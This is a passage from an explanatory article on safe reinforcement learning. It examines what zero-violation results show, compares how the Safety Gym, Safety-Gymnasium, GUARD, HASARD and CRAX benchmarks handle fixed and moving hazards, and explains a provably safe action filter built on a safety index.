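# Fixed and moving hazards in safe reinforcement learning tests: what a zero-violation result shows

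## What safe reinforcement learning measures

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains agents to do a task without causing harm along the way. Researchers usually report two numbers for each agent, one for how well it did the task and one for how often or how badly it broke a safety condition. When the second number is zero, how much that shows about the agent's safety depends on what the researchers counted as harm and what the hazards in the test could do.

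In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical score called the reward. A run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The designer has to specify how to score behaviour, but not the right behaviour itself. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, traces the safety problem to this trial and error, because an agent that learns by trying things will sometimes try dangerous ones. That usually does no harm in a simulator, but it might when the agent is operating next to a person.

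### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Ray and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Later results support their objection. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one fixed penalty weight. Those agents stayed within the safety limit on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

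The usual alternative keeps the two quantities apart. The environment gives the agent a reward and, separately, a cost, a number that records unsafe contact or entry at that step. The designer then sets a cost limit, the amount of cost per episode that the agent may incur and still count as safe. This set-up is the constrained Markov decision process, and in the form that Ray and colleagues use it reads:

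$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in one episode. The notation $\tau\sim\pi$ means that running the policy produces the trajectory. The step number is $t$, and the last step is $T$. The reward and cost at step $t$ are $r_t$ and $c_t$, and $d$ is the cost limit. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$. Many papers also discount later steps, so they count less in both sums.

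*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses $\rho$ for the probability distribution of each episode's starting state, and $\mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy's expected cost depends on both $\rho$ and $\mathcal{P}$, so it can change when either one changes, even if the policy stays the same.

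Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25, so an agent can act unsafely in 2.5% of steps and still satisfy the constraint.

### Four claims behind one word

An agent that averages 20 unsafe steps an episode counts as safe under a limit of 25. Suppose one robot brushes against an obstacle for exactly 20 steps in every episode. Another touches nothing in 49 out of 50 episodes, but in the fiftieth it drives into a hazard at the start and stays there for all 1,000 steps, so it also averages 20. Both robots pass because the constraint limits only the average, regardless of how the unsafe steps are spread across episodes.

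Published results contain cases like this. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, stays below 25. One of the agents they mark as safe, a simulated humanoid that had to walk without breaking a speed limit, averaged 19.3. (Some of their other tasks charge more for going deeper into a hazard, so a total there is not a count of steps.)

An average limit is reasonable for some kinds of harm. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before the battery runs down, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites small speed overshoots from which the machine can recover. But *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety on average is not enough for collision avoidance, because a single violation can be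 catastrophic.

A stricter claim, and the usual form of a zero-violation result, is that a stated set of final test episodes contained no violation. A violation may mean an unsafe step or an episode with at least one such step. Wagner and colleagues report both the share of episodes with zero cost and the average cost, and their results show that a method can keep its average cost below the limit while violations occur in many episodes. On a task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, their own method had an average cost of 18, below the customary limit of 25, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. The other 32% accounted for all of the cost, averaging about 56 each. The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. On a swimming task with a speed limit, an older method called CUP had a lower average cost than theirs, 0.14 against 0.87,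 but a smaller share of violation-free episodes, 90% against 98%.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, a bound that is useful only when that number is near zero. An expected 0.01 unsafe steps means that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation, but an expected 20 gives an upper bound of 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. When the limit is exactly zero, limiting the average cost is equivalent to requiring practically every episode to have zero cost, because costs are never negative. This applies to the true average, but a test measures a finite sample of episodes, which can be free of violations even when the true average is above zero.

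Neither claim covers what happened while the agent was learning. Wagner and colleagues explicitly leave this aside because they assume that training takes place in simulation or somewhere that contains the damage. For a robot that learns in a real room, a safety claim must also establish that no violation occurred during training. Results at the end of training can differ greatly from results over the whole of it. The humanoid with the final average of 19.3 exceeded its limit by more than 25 per episode, averaged over all of training, and that excess was larger than the limit itself. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting a cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. They concede that high costs early in training may barely affect this rate if the run is very long.

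The most demanding claim is a proof that no violation can occur. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "provably safe" only for methods with hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. Many of these methods rely on a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a safety condition. According to *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a positive cost limit rules out a proof of zero violations because it permits some violations. For a hard guarantee, someone must supply a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and the proof applies to that model.

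These claims have no simple order of strength, and a paper can make a strong version of one and a weak version of another. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their method satisfies its constraint in every episode of training, with high probability and under stated assumptions. Two of the assumptions are that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model and that at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics this prior knowledge allows. However, the constraint is on expected cost, and the paper notes that an individual run may still exceed the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with the stricter problem in which the constraint must hold with probability one, including during training. A reader cannot tell from the word "safe" in an abstract which kind of constraint a paper addresses.

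### Six kinds of test scenario

Each of the four claims is about a particular environment. Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room from the door to a charging dock on the far wall, and every step in which it touches anything on the way adds 1 to its cost.

In a fixed layout, three crates stand in the same places in every episode. Training can produce a policy that follows one safe path, and the robot could then drive that path using only its own position, with its crate sensors switched off. Ray and colleagues say they rearrange their benchmark layouts at the start of every episode to prevent this sort of memorisation.

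In a randomised static layout, the crates change position before each episode but stay still during it. The robot must find them with its sensors and apply a rule that works for arrangements it has never encountered. One clear look at the whole floor is enough, because a crate will still be there when the robot arrives. The robot also has to know its own stopping distance. Once it has stopped clear of the crates, it is safe for as long as it stays there, whereas a moving hazard could still hit it.

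Under scripted motion, a cleaning cart shuttles between two walls at a steady speed, whatever the robot does. A single snapshot doesn't show which way the cart is heading, so the robot needs the cart's velocity, or a memory of the last few observations from which to work it out. It must then compare the cart's arrival time at the crossing point with its own. Tomilin and colleagues include a harmless version of this in one of their tasks, where the goal drifts at a fixed velocity and the agent has to anticipate where it will be. If the cart starts from the same spot in every episode, the robot can still memorise the cart's timing instead of observing it.

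When the cart moves randomly, it no longer follows a timetable. It turns at unpredictable moments and travels at up to one metre per second, so the robot can predict at most that in three seconds the cart will be within three metres of where it is now. To be certain of avoiding contact, the robot must know the cart's top speed and stay out of everywhere the cart could reach in the time available. Otherwise it has to estimate the odds of contact and accept some risk. In a small room, the cart may be able to reach every route to the dock. A robot that accepts no risk would then never set off, and even waiting by the door may not be safe.

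Unlike the cart, a person who is watching the robot is a reactive agent. Where the person steps next depends on what the robot does, so the robot has to predict the response to its own moves. If the robot slows down, the person may go first; if it edges forward, the person may stop; or both may dodge to the same side. A considerate person can also hide a bad policy, because the violation count stays at zero if the robot drives straight ahead and the person jumps clear.

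An adversarial agent steers the cart to cause a collision. The adversary can also be a program that searches starting positions and timings for a combination that makes the robot fail. Knowing how carts usually behave helps little against either. The robot needs to know what the adversary is capable of, such as its top speed and where it may start, and must always have an escape from anything the adversary can do. If the cart is faster and more agile than the robot and the room is closed, a safe policy may not exist, and a collision is then weak evidence about the policy under test. The test designer has to limit the adversary enough that safety remains possible.

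In the notation above, randomising the crates changes only $\rho$, the distribution of starting states. Motion changes $\mathcal{P}$. With a scripted or random cart, the cart's part of $\mathcal{P}$ ignores the robot's action; with a reactive person it does not, and a different person makes a different $\mathcal{P}$. With an adversary the constraint itself changes form, from an average under one $\mathcal{P}$ to a worst case over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of them:

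$$\max_{\mathcal{P}\in\mathcal{U}}\ J_c(\pi,\mathcal{P})\le d$$

where $J_c(\pi,\mathcal{P})$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in the world that $\mathcal{P}$ describes. Vignola and colleagues start from a worst-case problem of this shape, although their set holds different guesses about the system's dynamics rather than different opponents.

The six are ordered by how freely the hazard can behave, but a freer hazard is not always harder to avoid. A pedestrian who gives way, for example, may well be easier to avoid than a fast cart that turns at random.

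Two robots could each cross the fixed room a thousand times without a violation, one by following a memorised path and the other by detecting obstacles and steering around them. If a crate is then pushed half a metre onto the usual path, the first robot will drive into it and the second will go around it, even though their test records were identical. Transfer means keeping the measured level of safety when conditions change in this way. The dispute over zero-violation results is about transfer, specifically what a zero in one kind of scenario implies about the other five.

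## The case for fixed hazards, and what the standard benchmarks contain

The memorised path was a known problem before safe reinforcement learning had a standard benchmark. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small two-dimensional test worlds, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, then tested them with the lava in a slightly different place. Agents that had reached the goal safely in training did badly in the test, and their training scores had not predicted this.

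The lava changed position between training and testing but stayed still during every episode. Later benchmarks covered changes of position thoroughly and motion much less, and there is a reasonable case for that.

### Random layouts as the answer to memorised paths

Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2019, puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena. The robot is Point, which turns and slides on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The task is Goal (move to a series of target spots), Button (press a series of buttons) or Push (push a box to a series of targets). Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, 18 of them with a safety constraint.

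The arena can contain five kinds of thing to avoid:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but pays a cost for entering.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, and the robot pays for touching or moving them.
- Pillars are rigid and immobile.
- Buttons incur a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are objects that move about by themselves.

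The software draws each episode's layout from a continuous range of positions, so an exact layout almost never recurs, which solves the lava problem. When the robot reaches a target in the Goal task, the next target appears somewhere new and the rest of the arena stays the same.

Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing. They contrast this with CoinRun, an earlier benchmark with separate training and test levels, and say their software makes such a split easy to add. The lack of a split matters less than it would with a handful of fixed maps, because every test episode uses a new layout. But that layout comes from the same distribution as the training ones, so a robot that has only practised among widely spaced hazards is never tested among tightly packed ones unless the experimenter sets up such a test.

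The benchmark measures the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward. If two agents stay within the limit and have trained for equally long, one ranks above the other only if it has a higher reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the remaining measure.

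Measuring reward alongside cost was essential. Ray and colleagues scaled each result against PPO, a standard training method that ignores cost. They tested PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty on cost for as long as the agent is over the limit, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to enforce the limit at every update. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess cost to 2.6% of PPO's but got only 24% of its reward, while CPO got 78% of the reward with 59% of the excess cost. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was about 2% of PPO's, which would look like a near-success on cost alone, but its reward was 0.0 to the precision reported. When most hazards stay in place, a robot that makes no progress has little opportunity to hit them.

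### What still hazards make possible

None of the main benchmark papers defends fixed hazards as a principle, so the case for them has to be assembled from the reasons designers give for their test designs. The first reason is fair comparison. Ray and colleagues complained that every paper used its own environments and procedures, so nobody could tell which methods were better. A fair comparison should give each method the same problem. When hazards don't move on their own, a policy can't change where they are, except by moving vases. If the hazards were people who step aside or hurry past, a timid robot and a bold one would create different traffic, and the difference between their scores would partly reflect that traffic.

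This is a good argument against using reactive agents in a first test. It doesn't apply to scripted motion, because a cart on a timetable moves the same way whichever robot is in the room. Random motion is also repeatable if the experimenter fixes the sequence of random numbers.

A better argument for keeping every hazard still is that it separates one difficulty from another. Safety Gym's level 0 lets researchers check whether an agent can do the task before they test whether it can do it safely. The simple robots serve a similar purpose. A Lagrangian method built on TRPO, another standard training method, earned 57% of PPO's reward on Point and 5% on Doggo, with an excess cost of at most 2% on both. Ray and colleagues concluded that existing methods can make progress on the constraint when learning to walk is not part of the problem. Prediction, like walking, is a separate skill from obeying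 the constraint. If a robot hits a moving object, it may have handled the constraint badly or misjudged where the object was going, and the cost does not show which.

Adding difficulties to a test can also make it so hard that every method fails, and then it can't show which method handles constraints best. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings in the CRAX benchmark with camera images, no method they tried learned anything meaningful on five of the eight tasks, not even plain PPO, which was free to ignore safety.

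Fixed hazards also make failures easy to trace. Tomilin and colleagues plot the path of a Point robot through one episode of their Goal task, marking in red each step that incurred cost. The robot trained by PPO drives through hazards on its way between targets. The robot trained by CRPO, a constrained method, goes around most of them and still reaches 31 targets, compared with 33 for PPO. The plot shows what went wrong and that there was a way around the hazards.

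With moving hazards, the designer has to make sure that the agent can always avoid them. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, includes a task in which the agent hops between platforms above lava. At the harder levels the platforms change position at set intervals, so one could vanish from under an agent that had done nothing wrong. *HASARD* therefore makes the agent briefly invulnerable after each change, so that it can always avoid the cost. This keeps the score fair, but it protects the agent at the moment when the motion is most dangerous.

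The last argument for fixed hazards is that researchers can repeat a simple test many times, which matters because reinforcement learning results vary from one training run to the next. CRAX, published in June 2026, goes furthest in this direction by running both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. On the three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues timed, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They estimated that their full set of experiments would take two weeks on one processor, compared with close to a year on the older software.

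However, the need for fast simulation is not strictly a reason to keep hazards fixed. A cart that follows a timetable takes very little compute to simulate. HASARD runs at up to 50,000 steps a second on standard hardware with creatures wandering around the map, and CRAX itself has a moving target in one of its tasks.

### What CRAX measured

CRAX, which takes this approach, has eight tasks at three levels each. In the main experiments, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps per run, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The safety test required an average cost below 25 over 128 evaluation episodes.

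No method was best everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most often, on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method on only two. P3O, which increases a penalty step by step when the agent breaks the constraint, had the highest safe reward on eight and stayed within the limit on 17. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy while bounding its safety cost, had the highest safe reward on six and stayed within the limit on 20. At the easiest level, FOCOPS did best on navigation and on a reaching task with a robot arm, and worst on tasks that required walking forward.

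Plain PPO, which is trained without the cost signal, also won two of the 24. On two of the easiest tasks, a humanoid moving under a low ceiling and a walker stepping between marked zones, PPO still finished within the limit. Passing those two tasks at that level therefore doesn't show that a constrained method can handle a constraint, because they lacked the trade-off between reward and safety that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

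The large number of runs exposed another weakness in the comparison. PPO and its relatives have a setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how much each update may change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward of three methods on the Push task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. So a ranking of constraint-handling methods can depend on ordinary tuning even when no hazard moves. This weakens the claim that the test isolates constraint handling, but it also supports using tests that need little compute, because detecting this dependence takes many runs.

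CRAX includes an experiment on "safety transfer", a term that could mislead a reader who wants to know whether safety survives a change of hazards. Tomilin and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the hardest level without a constraint for half of the steps, then used it as the starting point for a constrained method, which trained on the same level for the other half. The agent carried over its skill at the task and learned safety afterwards. They compared this approach with direct training and with a curriculum in which the agent worked up through the three levels.

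The results varied by task. Neither alternative beat direct training on Goal, but both helped on the walker's path, where direct training had produced overcautious agents that left much of their permitted cost unused. With the robot arm, the curriculum improved every method but one, while starting from the unconstrained agent left every method except FOCOPS over the limit. Because all the agents kept training at the level where they were finally tested, the experiment does not measure whether a safe agent stays safe among hazards it has not trained with.

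### Which hazards move, and by what rule

In Safety Gym, gremlins are the only hazards that move by themselves, and they appear only in the Button task. That task has three robots and two constrained levels, so gremlins appear in 6 of the 18 constrained environments. For researchers with less computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six: Point on Goal at both levels, Point on Button and on Push at level 1, and Car and Doggo on Goal at level 1. Of those six, only Point on Button has gremlins.

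Even in the Button environments, the published scores don't show how well the robots avoided gremlins. The software reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues used only the combined signal in their experiments. A cost of 40 in a Button episode could come from gremlins, floor hazards, wrong buttons or any mixture of these.

The baseline agents were also poorly equipped to deal with moving obstacles. None of the sensors that Ray and colleagues list gives an obstacle's velocity. The agents' policies were feedforward networks, which choose an action from the current observation alone, so the agents had no direct way to tell which way a gremlin was heading.

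Ray and colleagues' only description of how gremlins move is that they move quickly and the robot must keep out of their path. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the successor benchmark, keeps the gremlins and describes them just as briefly, as moving objects "that can interact with the agent". This could mean that gremlins react to the robot, or only that the two can collide. *HASARD* supports the second reading, stating that the hazards in Safety-Gymnasium's camera-based tasks either stay still or follow predetermined trajectories. On that account, gremlins' motion is scripted.

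Safety-Gymnasium widened the range of robots and tasks much more than the range of moving hazards. It added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and tasks such as running under a speed limit, which applies to the robot's own body and involves no external hazard. In its list of constraints, gremlins are still the only hazard that moves independently. The benchmark also offers multi-agent scenarios, but the multi-agent robots that Ji and colleagues describe come from dividing one robot's body among several controllers, such as one for each part of an ant. Their formal model is fully cooperative, and all the agents share a single reward. Such a test measures coordination within a team and provides little evidence about how safely a robot crosses the path of an agent outside its team.

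GUARD went further. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, built on Safety Gym and added "ghosts", dangerous areas that move towards the robot. Their rule for a ghost's velocity is:

$$\dot{x}_g=\begin{cases} v_0\,(x_o-x_g) & \text{if } \lVert x_o-x_g\rVert>r_0\\[2pt] v_1\,(x_r-x_g) & \text{if } \lVert x_o-x_g\rVert\le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert x_r-x_g\rVert>r_1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } \lVert x_o-x_g\rVert\le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert x_r-x_g\rVert\le r_1\end{cases}$$

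Here $x_g$, $x_r$ and $x_o$ are the positions of the ghost, the robot and the centre of the arena. A ghost further than $r_0$ from the centre moves back towards it. Otherwise it moves towards the robot and stops once it is within a distance $r_1$. The constants $v_0$ and $v_1$ set its speed, which is proportional to its distance from its target. If $v_1$ is 0.1 per second, a ghost two metres from the robot approaches at 0.2 metres per second and slows to 0.1 at one metre.

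Zhao and colleagues call this adversarial. A ghost is a reactive agent because it responds to the robot, but it is a mild opponent. It doesn't move to cut the robot off, it slows down as it gets closer, and it stops at $r_1$. Whether a stopped ghost is touching the robot depends on $r_1$ and the ghost's size, both of which the user can adjust. The ghost is also easy to predict because it always heads straight for the robot. Its direction can be worked out from its position alone, so a network without memory has nearly all the information it needs.

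The results loosely fit this account. Zhao and colleagues trained nine robots on the Goal task with either eight still hazards or eight ghosts. In their figures, cost under TRPO, which ignores safety, rose for eight of the nine robots when ghosts replaced still hazards, although they write that it rose for all nine. For a six-jointed arm the cost more than tripled, from 15 to 49. For the two-legged Walker it hardly changed (9.8 to 9.9), and for Point it fell from 7.5 to 6.8.

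With the Lagrangian version of TRPO, which takes cost into account, six of the nine robots had a lower cost among ghosts than among still hazards. Each figure is an average over only two random seeds, so small differences mean little, but it would still be hard to argue from these results that a hazard becomes more dangerous simply by reacting. The agents that faced ghosts had also trained with them, so the comparison shows how hard each setting is to learn. It does not show how an agent trained only with still hazards would do among ghosts.

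Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every constrained method because they wanted policies without violations. They report that the standard constrained methods had difficulty reaching zero cost with either kind of hazard.

HASARD has the most varied motion of these benchmarks. Its agents see through a first-person camera and use a recurrent network to remember earlier frames. In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels and incurs a cost for killing the neutral creatures that roam among them or for getting hurt itself. Every five seconds, the game sends each creature to one of seven patrol points at random. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets from a fixed position at targets that run between the left and right sides of the map, while neutral figures drift slowly and randomly nearby. Here the moving figures are the ones at risk, since nothing in the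 task can hurt the agent.

The other four tasks have less motion. The platforms in Volcanic Venture stay put at level 1, change places at level 2 and also bob up and down at level 3. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down pillars and must avoid a long fall, and the pillars move only at level 3. In the remaining two tasks, the harmful objects lie still, although new ones may appear during an episode. By this count, motion affects the agent's safety in two of the six tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3.

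The HASARD paper lists still or predetermined hazards among Safety-Gymnasium's shortcomings, and the HASARD benchmark adds random motion. But the paper describes no creature, platform or pillar that changes course in response to the agent. For example, a patrolling creature walks to its next point whether or not the agent is aiming at the barrel beside it.

They also ran a strict version of the six level 1 tasks, in which a violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded only on Precipice Plunge, where nothing moves at that level, and earned almost no reward on the other five. Three of those five also have fixed hazards, so motion can't explain the difference.

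CRAX, the newest of the five benchmarks, has no moving hazards in any of its task descriptions, although the oldest benchmark does include them. In the two harder levels of CRAX's Push task, the target into which the robot must push a block moves, at a velocity setting of 0.3 or 0.6. The table of settings that distinguish the levels includes the number of hazards and the gaps between them, but no hazard speed. Three of the eight tasks (Velocity, Height and Lift) have no external hazards, because they constrain the robot's own speed, posture or footing. CRAX took its navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium but left out Button, the task with the gremlins.

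| Benchmark | What moves | Rule | Does it react to the tested agent? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019), Ray and colleagues | Gremlins | Not stated in the paper | Not stated in the paper | 6 of 18 constrained environments |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023), Ji and colleagues | Gremlins | Predetermined paths, according to HASARD's creators | No, on that account | Only moving type in the list of constraints |
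| GUARD (2023), Zhao and colleagues | Ghosts | Head for the robot, then stop at a set distance | Yes | 36 of 72 environments, 9 of the 45 with reported results |
| HASARD (2025), Tomilin and colleagues | Creatures, platforms, pillars | Random patrols and drift, timed changes, bobbing | None described | 2, 3 and 4 of six tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| CRAX (2026), Tomilin and colleagues | No hazards; the target in Push | Fixed velocity | No | Push at levels 2 and 3 |

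### Varying position without varying motion

Testing on random layouts can catch a robot that has memorised a path, but not one that treats every object as stationary. A robot that simply steers around whatever its sensors show at that moment could pass ten thousand random layouts without a violation, because its rule is sound as long as nothing moves. If a cart crosses from the left, the same robot may steer into the space that the cart is about to enter.

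The most serious objection to the standard benchmarks is that they test a robot among objects that stay where they are. Using more layouts or seeds doesn't answer this objection, because it only measures the robot's performance among those objects more precisely.

The designers can reply that they built tools as well as test suites. Safety Gym lets a user put any number of any kind of hazard into any task, so a user can add gremlins to Goal by changing the configuration. Ji and colleagues say that a customised environment takes about 100 lines of code in Safety-Gymnasium. GUARD's ghosts are good evidence for the reply, since Zhao and colleagues made them by extending Safety Gym and let users control how fast and how persistently the ghosts chase. CRAX is somewhat more restricted, because its physics engine doesn't yet support some types of collision between rigid bodies.

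The designers also never claimed that a good score would carry over to the real world. Ray and colleagues describe their arenas as inspired by practical problems in robotics, but not as exact simulations of them. HASARD says more bluntly that an agent that excels at its tasks "would not be anywhere near capable when deployed" in applications such as self-driving cars. On this view, a zero-violation result with fixed hazards shows that a method can learn to respect a constraint around them when a safe solution exists, which is reasonable to establish before trying anything harder.

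The lack of motion is therefore a default that anyone can change, but defaults strongly influence what gets measured. GUARD has as many environments with ghosts as with still hazards, yet Zhao and colleagues reported results for all 36 environments with still hazards and only 9 of those with ghosts. Ray and colleagues suggested testing transfer by training an agent on level 1 of a task and moving it to level 2, which has more hazards and sometimes new kinds. However, none of the ready-made pairs of levels moves an agent from an arena without gremlins to one with them.

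A researcher who changes the defaults also loses the main advantage of using a standard benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues made CRAX's navigation tasks harder than the Safety-Gymnasium originals, and they warn that scores on the two are no longer comparable. Similarly, adding gremlins to Goal would give more information about moving hazards, but there would be no published results to compare the new scores with until other groups ran the same modified task.

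## The case that a proof makes zero violations transfer

Every test described so far covers only a sample of episodes, so readers have to infer what would happen in the rest. A proof could remove the need for that inference. If someone proves that a robot never touches an obstacle as long as certain assumptions hold, the result applies in every room where they hold, including untested ones. Zero violations then transfer to any new room that satisfies the assumptions, however little it resembles the old one.

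The proofs are usually about a safety filter rather than the trained policy. Because the filter can override any action, the guarantee holds from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop such a filter in full and test it on Safety Gym. A shorter version from 2021 assumed that the controller reacts almost instantly, and the 2024 paper extends the proof to controllers that act at intervals. The first author, Weiye Zhao, also led the work on the GUARD benchmark.

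### A safety index that includes speed

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot approaching an obstacle. In some positions, the robot hasn't touched the obstacle yet but can't avoid hitting it, even by braking fully or turning as hard as possible to either side. In front of a still obstacle, the region made up of these positions grows roughly with the braking distance. If the obstacle is crossing the robot's path, the region also depends on their relative motion. A controller that monitors only the current distance may drive into this region.

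The filter therefore needs a measure of danger that rises before contact. Zhao and colleagues use a safety index, $\phi$, which combines distance with the rate at which the distance is changing:

$$\phi=\max_i\phi_i,\qquad \phi_i=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d_i^{\,n}-k\,\dot d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the robot's centre to the centre of obstacle $i$, and $\dot d_i$ is its rate of change, which is negative when the two are getting closer. The smallest permitted distance is $d_{\min}$, which must be at least the sum of the two radii. The designer chooses an extra margin $\sigma$, the weight $k$ given to the closing speed, and $n$, which sets how the index varies with distance. A state passes if $\phi$ is zero or less.

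When $n=1$, the condition $\phi_i\le 0$ rearranges to

$$d_i\ \ge\ d_{\min}+\sigma+k\times(\text{closing speed})$$

so $k$ is a time in seconds. If $k$ is 0.5, a robot closing at 1 m/s must keep half a metre beyond the base margin, $d_{\min}+\sigma$, and a robot closing at 0.2 m/s must keep 10 cm.

Zhao and colleagues tested the speed term by plotting how each available action would change the index in a randomly chosen unsafe state. No action lowered the index when it used distance alone, but some did when it included the speed term, and the number of such actions grew with $k$. But a larger $k$ makes the robot more cautious and lowers its reward, so the best $k$ is the smallest one that leaves the robot a safe action in every state.

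### Correcting each action

At each step the policy proposes an action $u^r$, and the filter looks for the closest action $u$ that satisfies a condition on the index:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u^r\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(f(x,u))\le\max\{\phi(x)-\eta,\,0\}$$

The function $f(x,u)$ gives the next state when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$. If the index is at or below zero, it has to stay there. If it is positive, for instance because the robot started in an unsafe position, it has to fall by at least $\eta$ or reach zero.

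Earlier filters of this kind needed the equations behind $f$, but this one needs only a simulator it can query, which is why the method is called implicit. To test an action, the filter runs the simulator one step ahead, computes the index and restores the simulator to its previous state.

The search starts from the proposed action and moves outwards in several random directions, doubling its step each time, until it reaches an action that passes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a failing action and a passing one to locate the edge of the safe region within a set tolerance. The robot takes the edge action closest to the proposed one. If no direction reaches a safe action, the filter samples the robot's whole range of actions on a finer and finer grid until it finds one.

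Zhao and colleagues used ten search directions for Safety Gym's Point robot, which has two control dimensions, and a correction took 0.076 seconds on average. For the four-legged Doggo, which has twelve, they used twenty directions and a correction took 0.461 seconds. Running the simulator accounted for about 98% of the computation in their tests on Point. Using fewer directions saves time but produces worse substitute actions. With three directions instead of ten, Point's reward fell by about a quarter.

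### Why the robot stays in the safe set

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Zhao and colleagues prove forward invariance for the set of states in which the robot is at least $d_{\min}$ from every obstacle and the index is zero or less.

They first show that a safe action always exists. The hardest case is a robot heading straight for an obstacle at full speed, because turning then has no immediate effect on the closing speed and only braking helps. If the brakes are good enough for that case, they are good enough for every other. This gives the design rule for the index:

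$$\frac{n\,(\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}+k\,v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k}\ \le\ \frac{|a_{\min}|}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the greatest speed of the robot relative to the obstacle and $|a_{\min}|$ is the strongest relative braking. With $n=1$ the numerator on the left is 1, and the rule becomes $k\ge v_{\max}/|a_{\min}|$.

The simple form has an intuitive explanation. At the edge of the permitted region, a robot closing at speed $v$ has a gap of $kv$ beyond the base margin. The gap shrinks at rate $v$, so the permitted speed falls at rate $v/k$, and the robot must be able to decelerate at least that fast.

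When there are several obstacles, the proof assumes that at most one is critical at any moment, meaning that its own index has reached zero. The filter then only has to handle that obstacle, because no action can make the others unsafe within one very short step.

The next part of the proof shows that the search always succeeds. If there is a region of safe actions, however small, a fine enough grid will include a safe action. The last step is to show that a low index keeps the robot clear of obstacles. When the robot is exactly at the minimum distance, the condition $\phi\le0$ reduces to $k\dot d\ge\sigma$, so the distance is already increasing.

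This version of the argument treats time as continuous, which matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot driving past one still obstacle in steps of 0.01 seconds. With a filter that ignored the step length, the index jumped to a large positive value about halfway through the run, while with one that accounted for it, the index fell steadily to below zero. The 2024 proof therefore requires a larger margin and a larger $k$. It also adds a rule to stop a robot that starts in an unsafe state from circling the obstacle at a constant distance and never recovering.

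### Zero cost among still hazards

The main experiments used the Point robot in eight environments built with Safety Gym. The robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it, and each arena contained one or four obstacles, either floor hazards or pillars.

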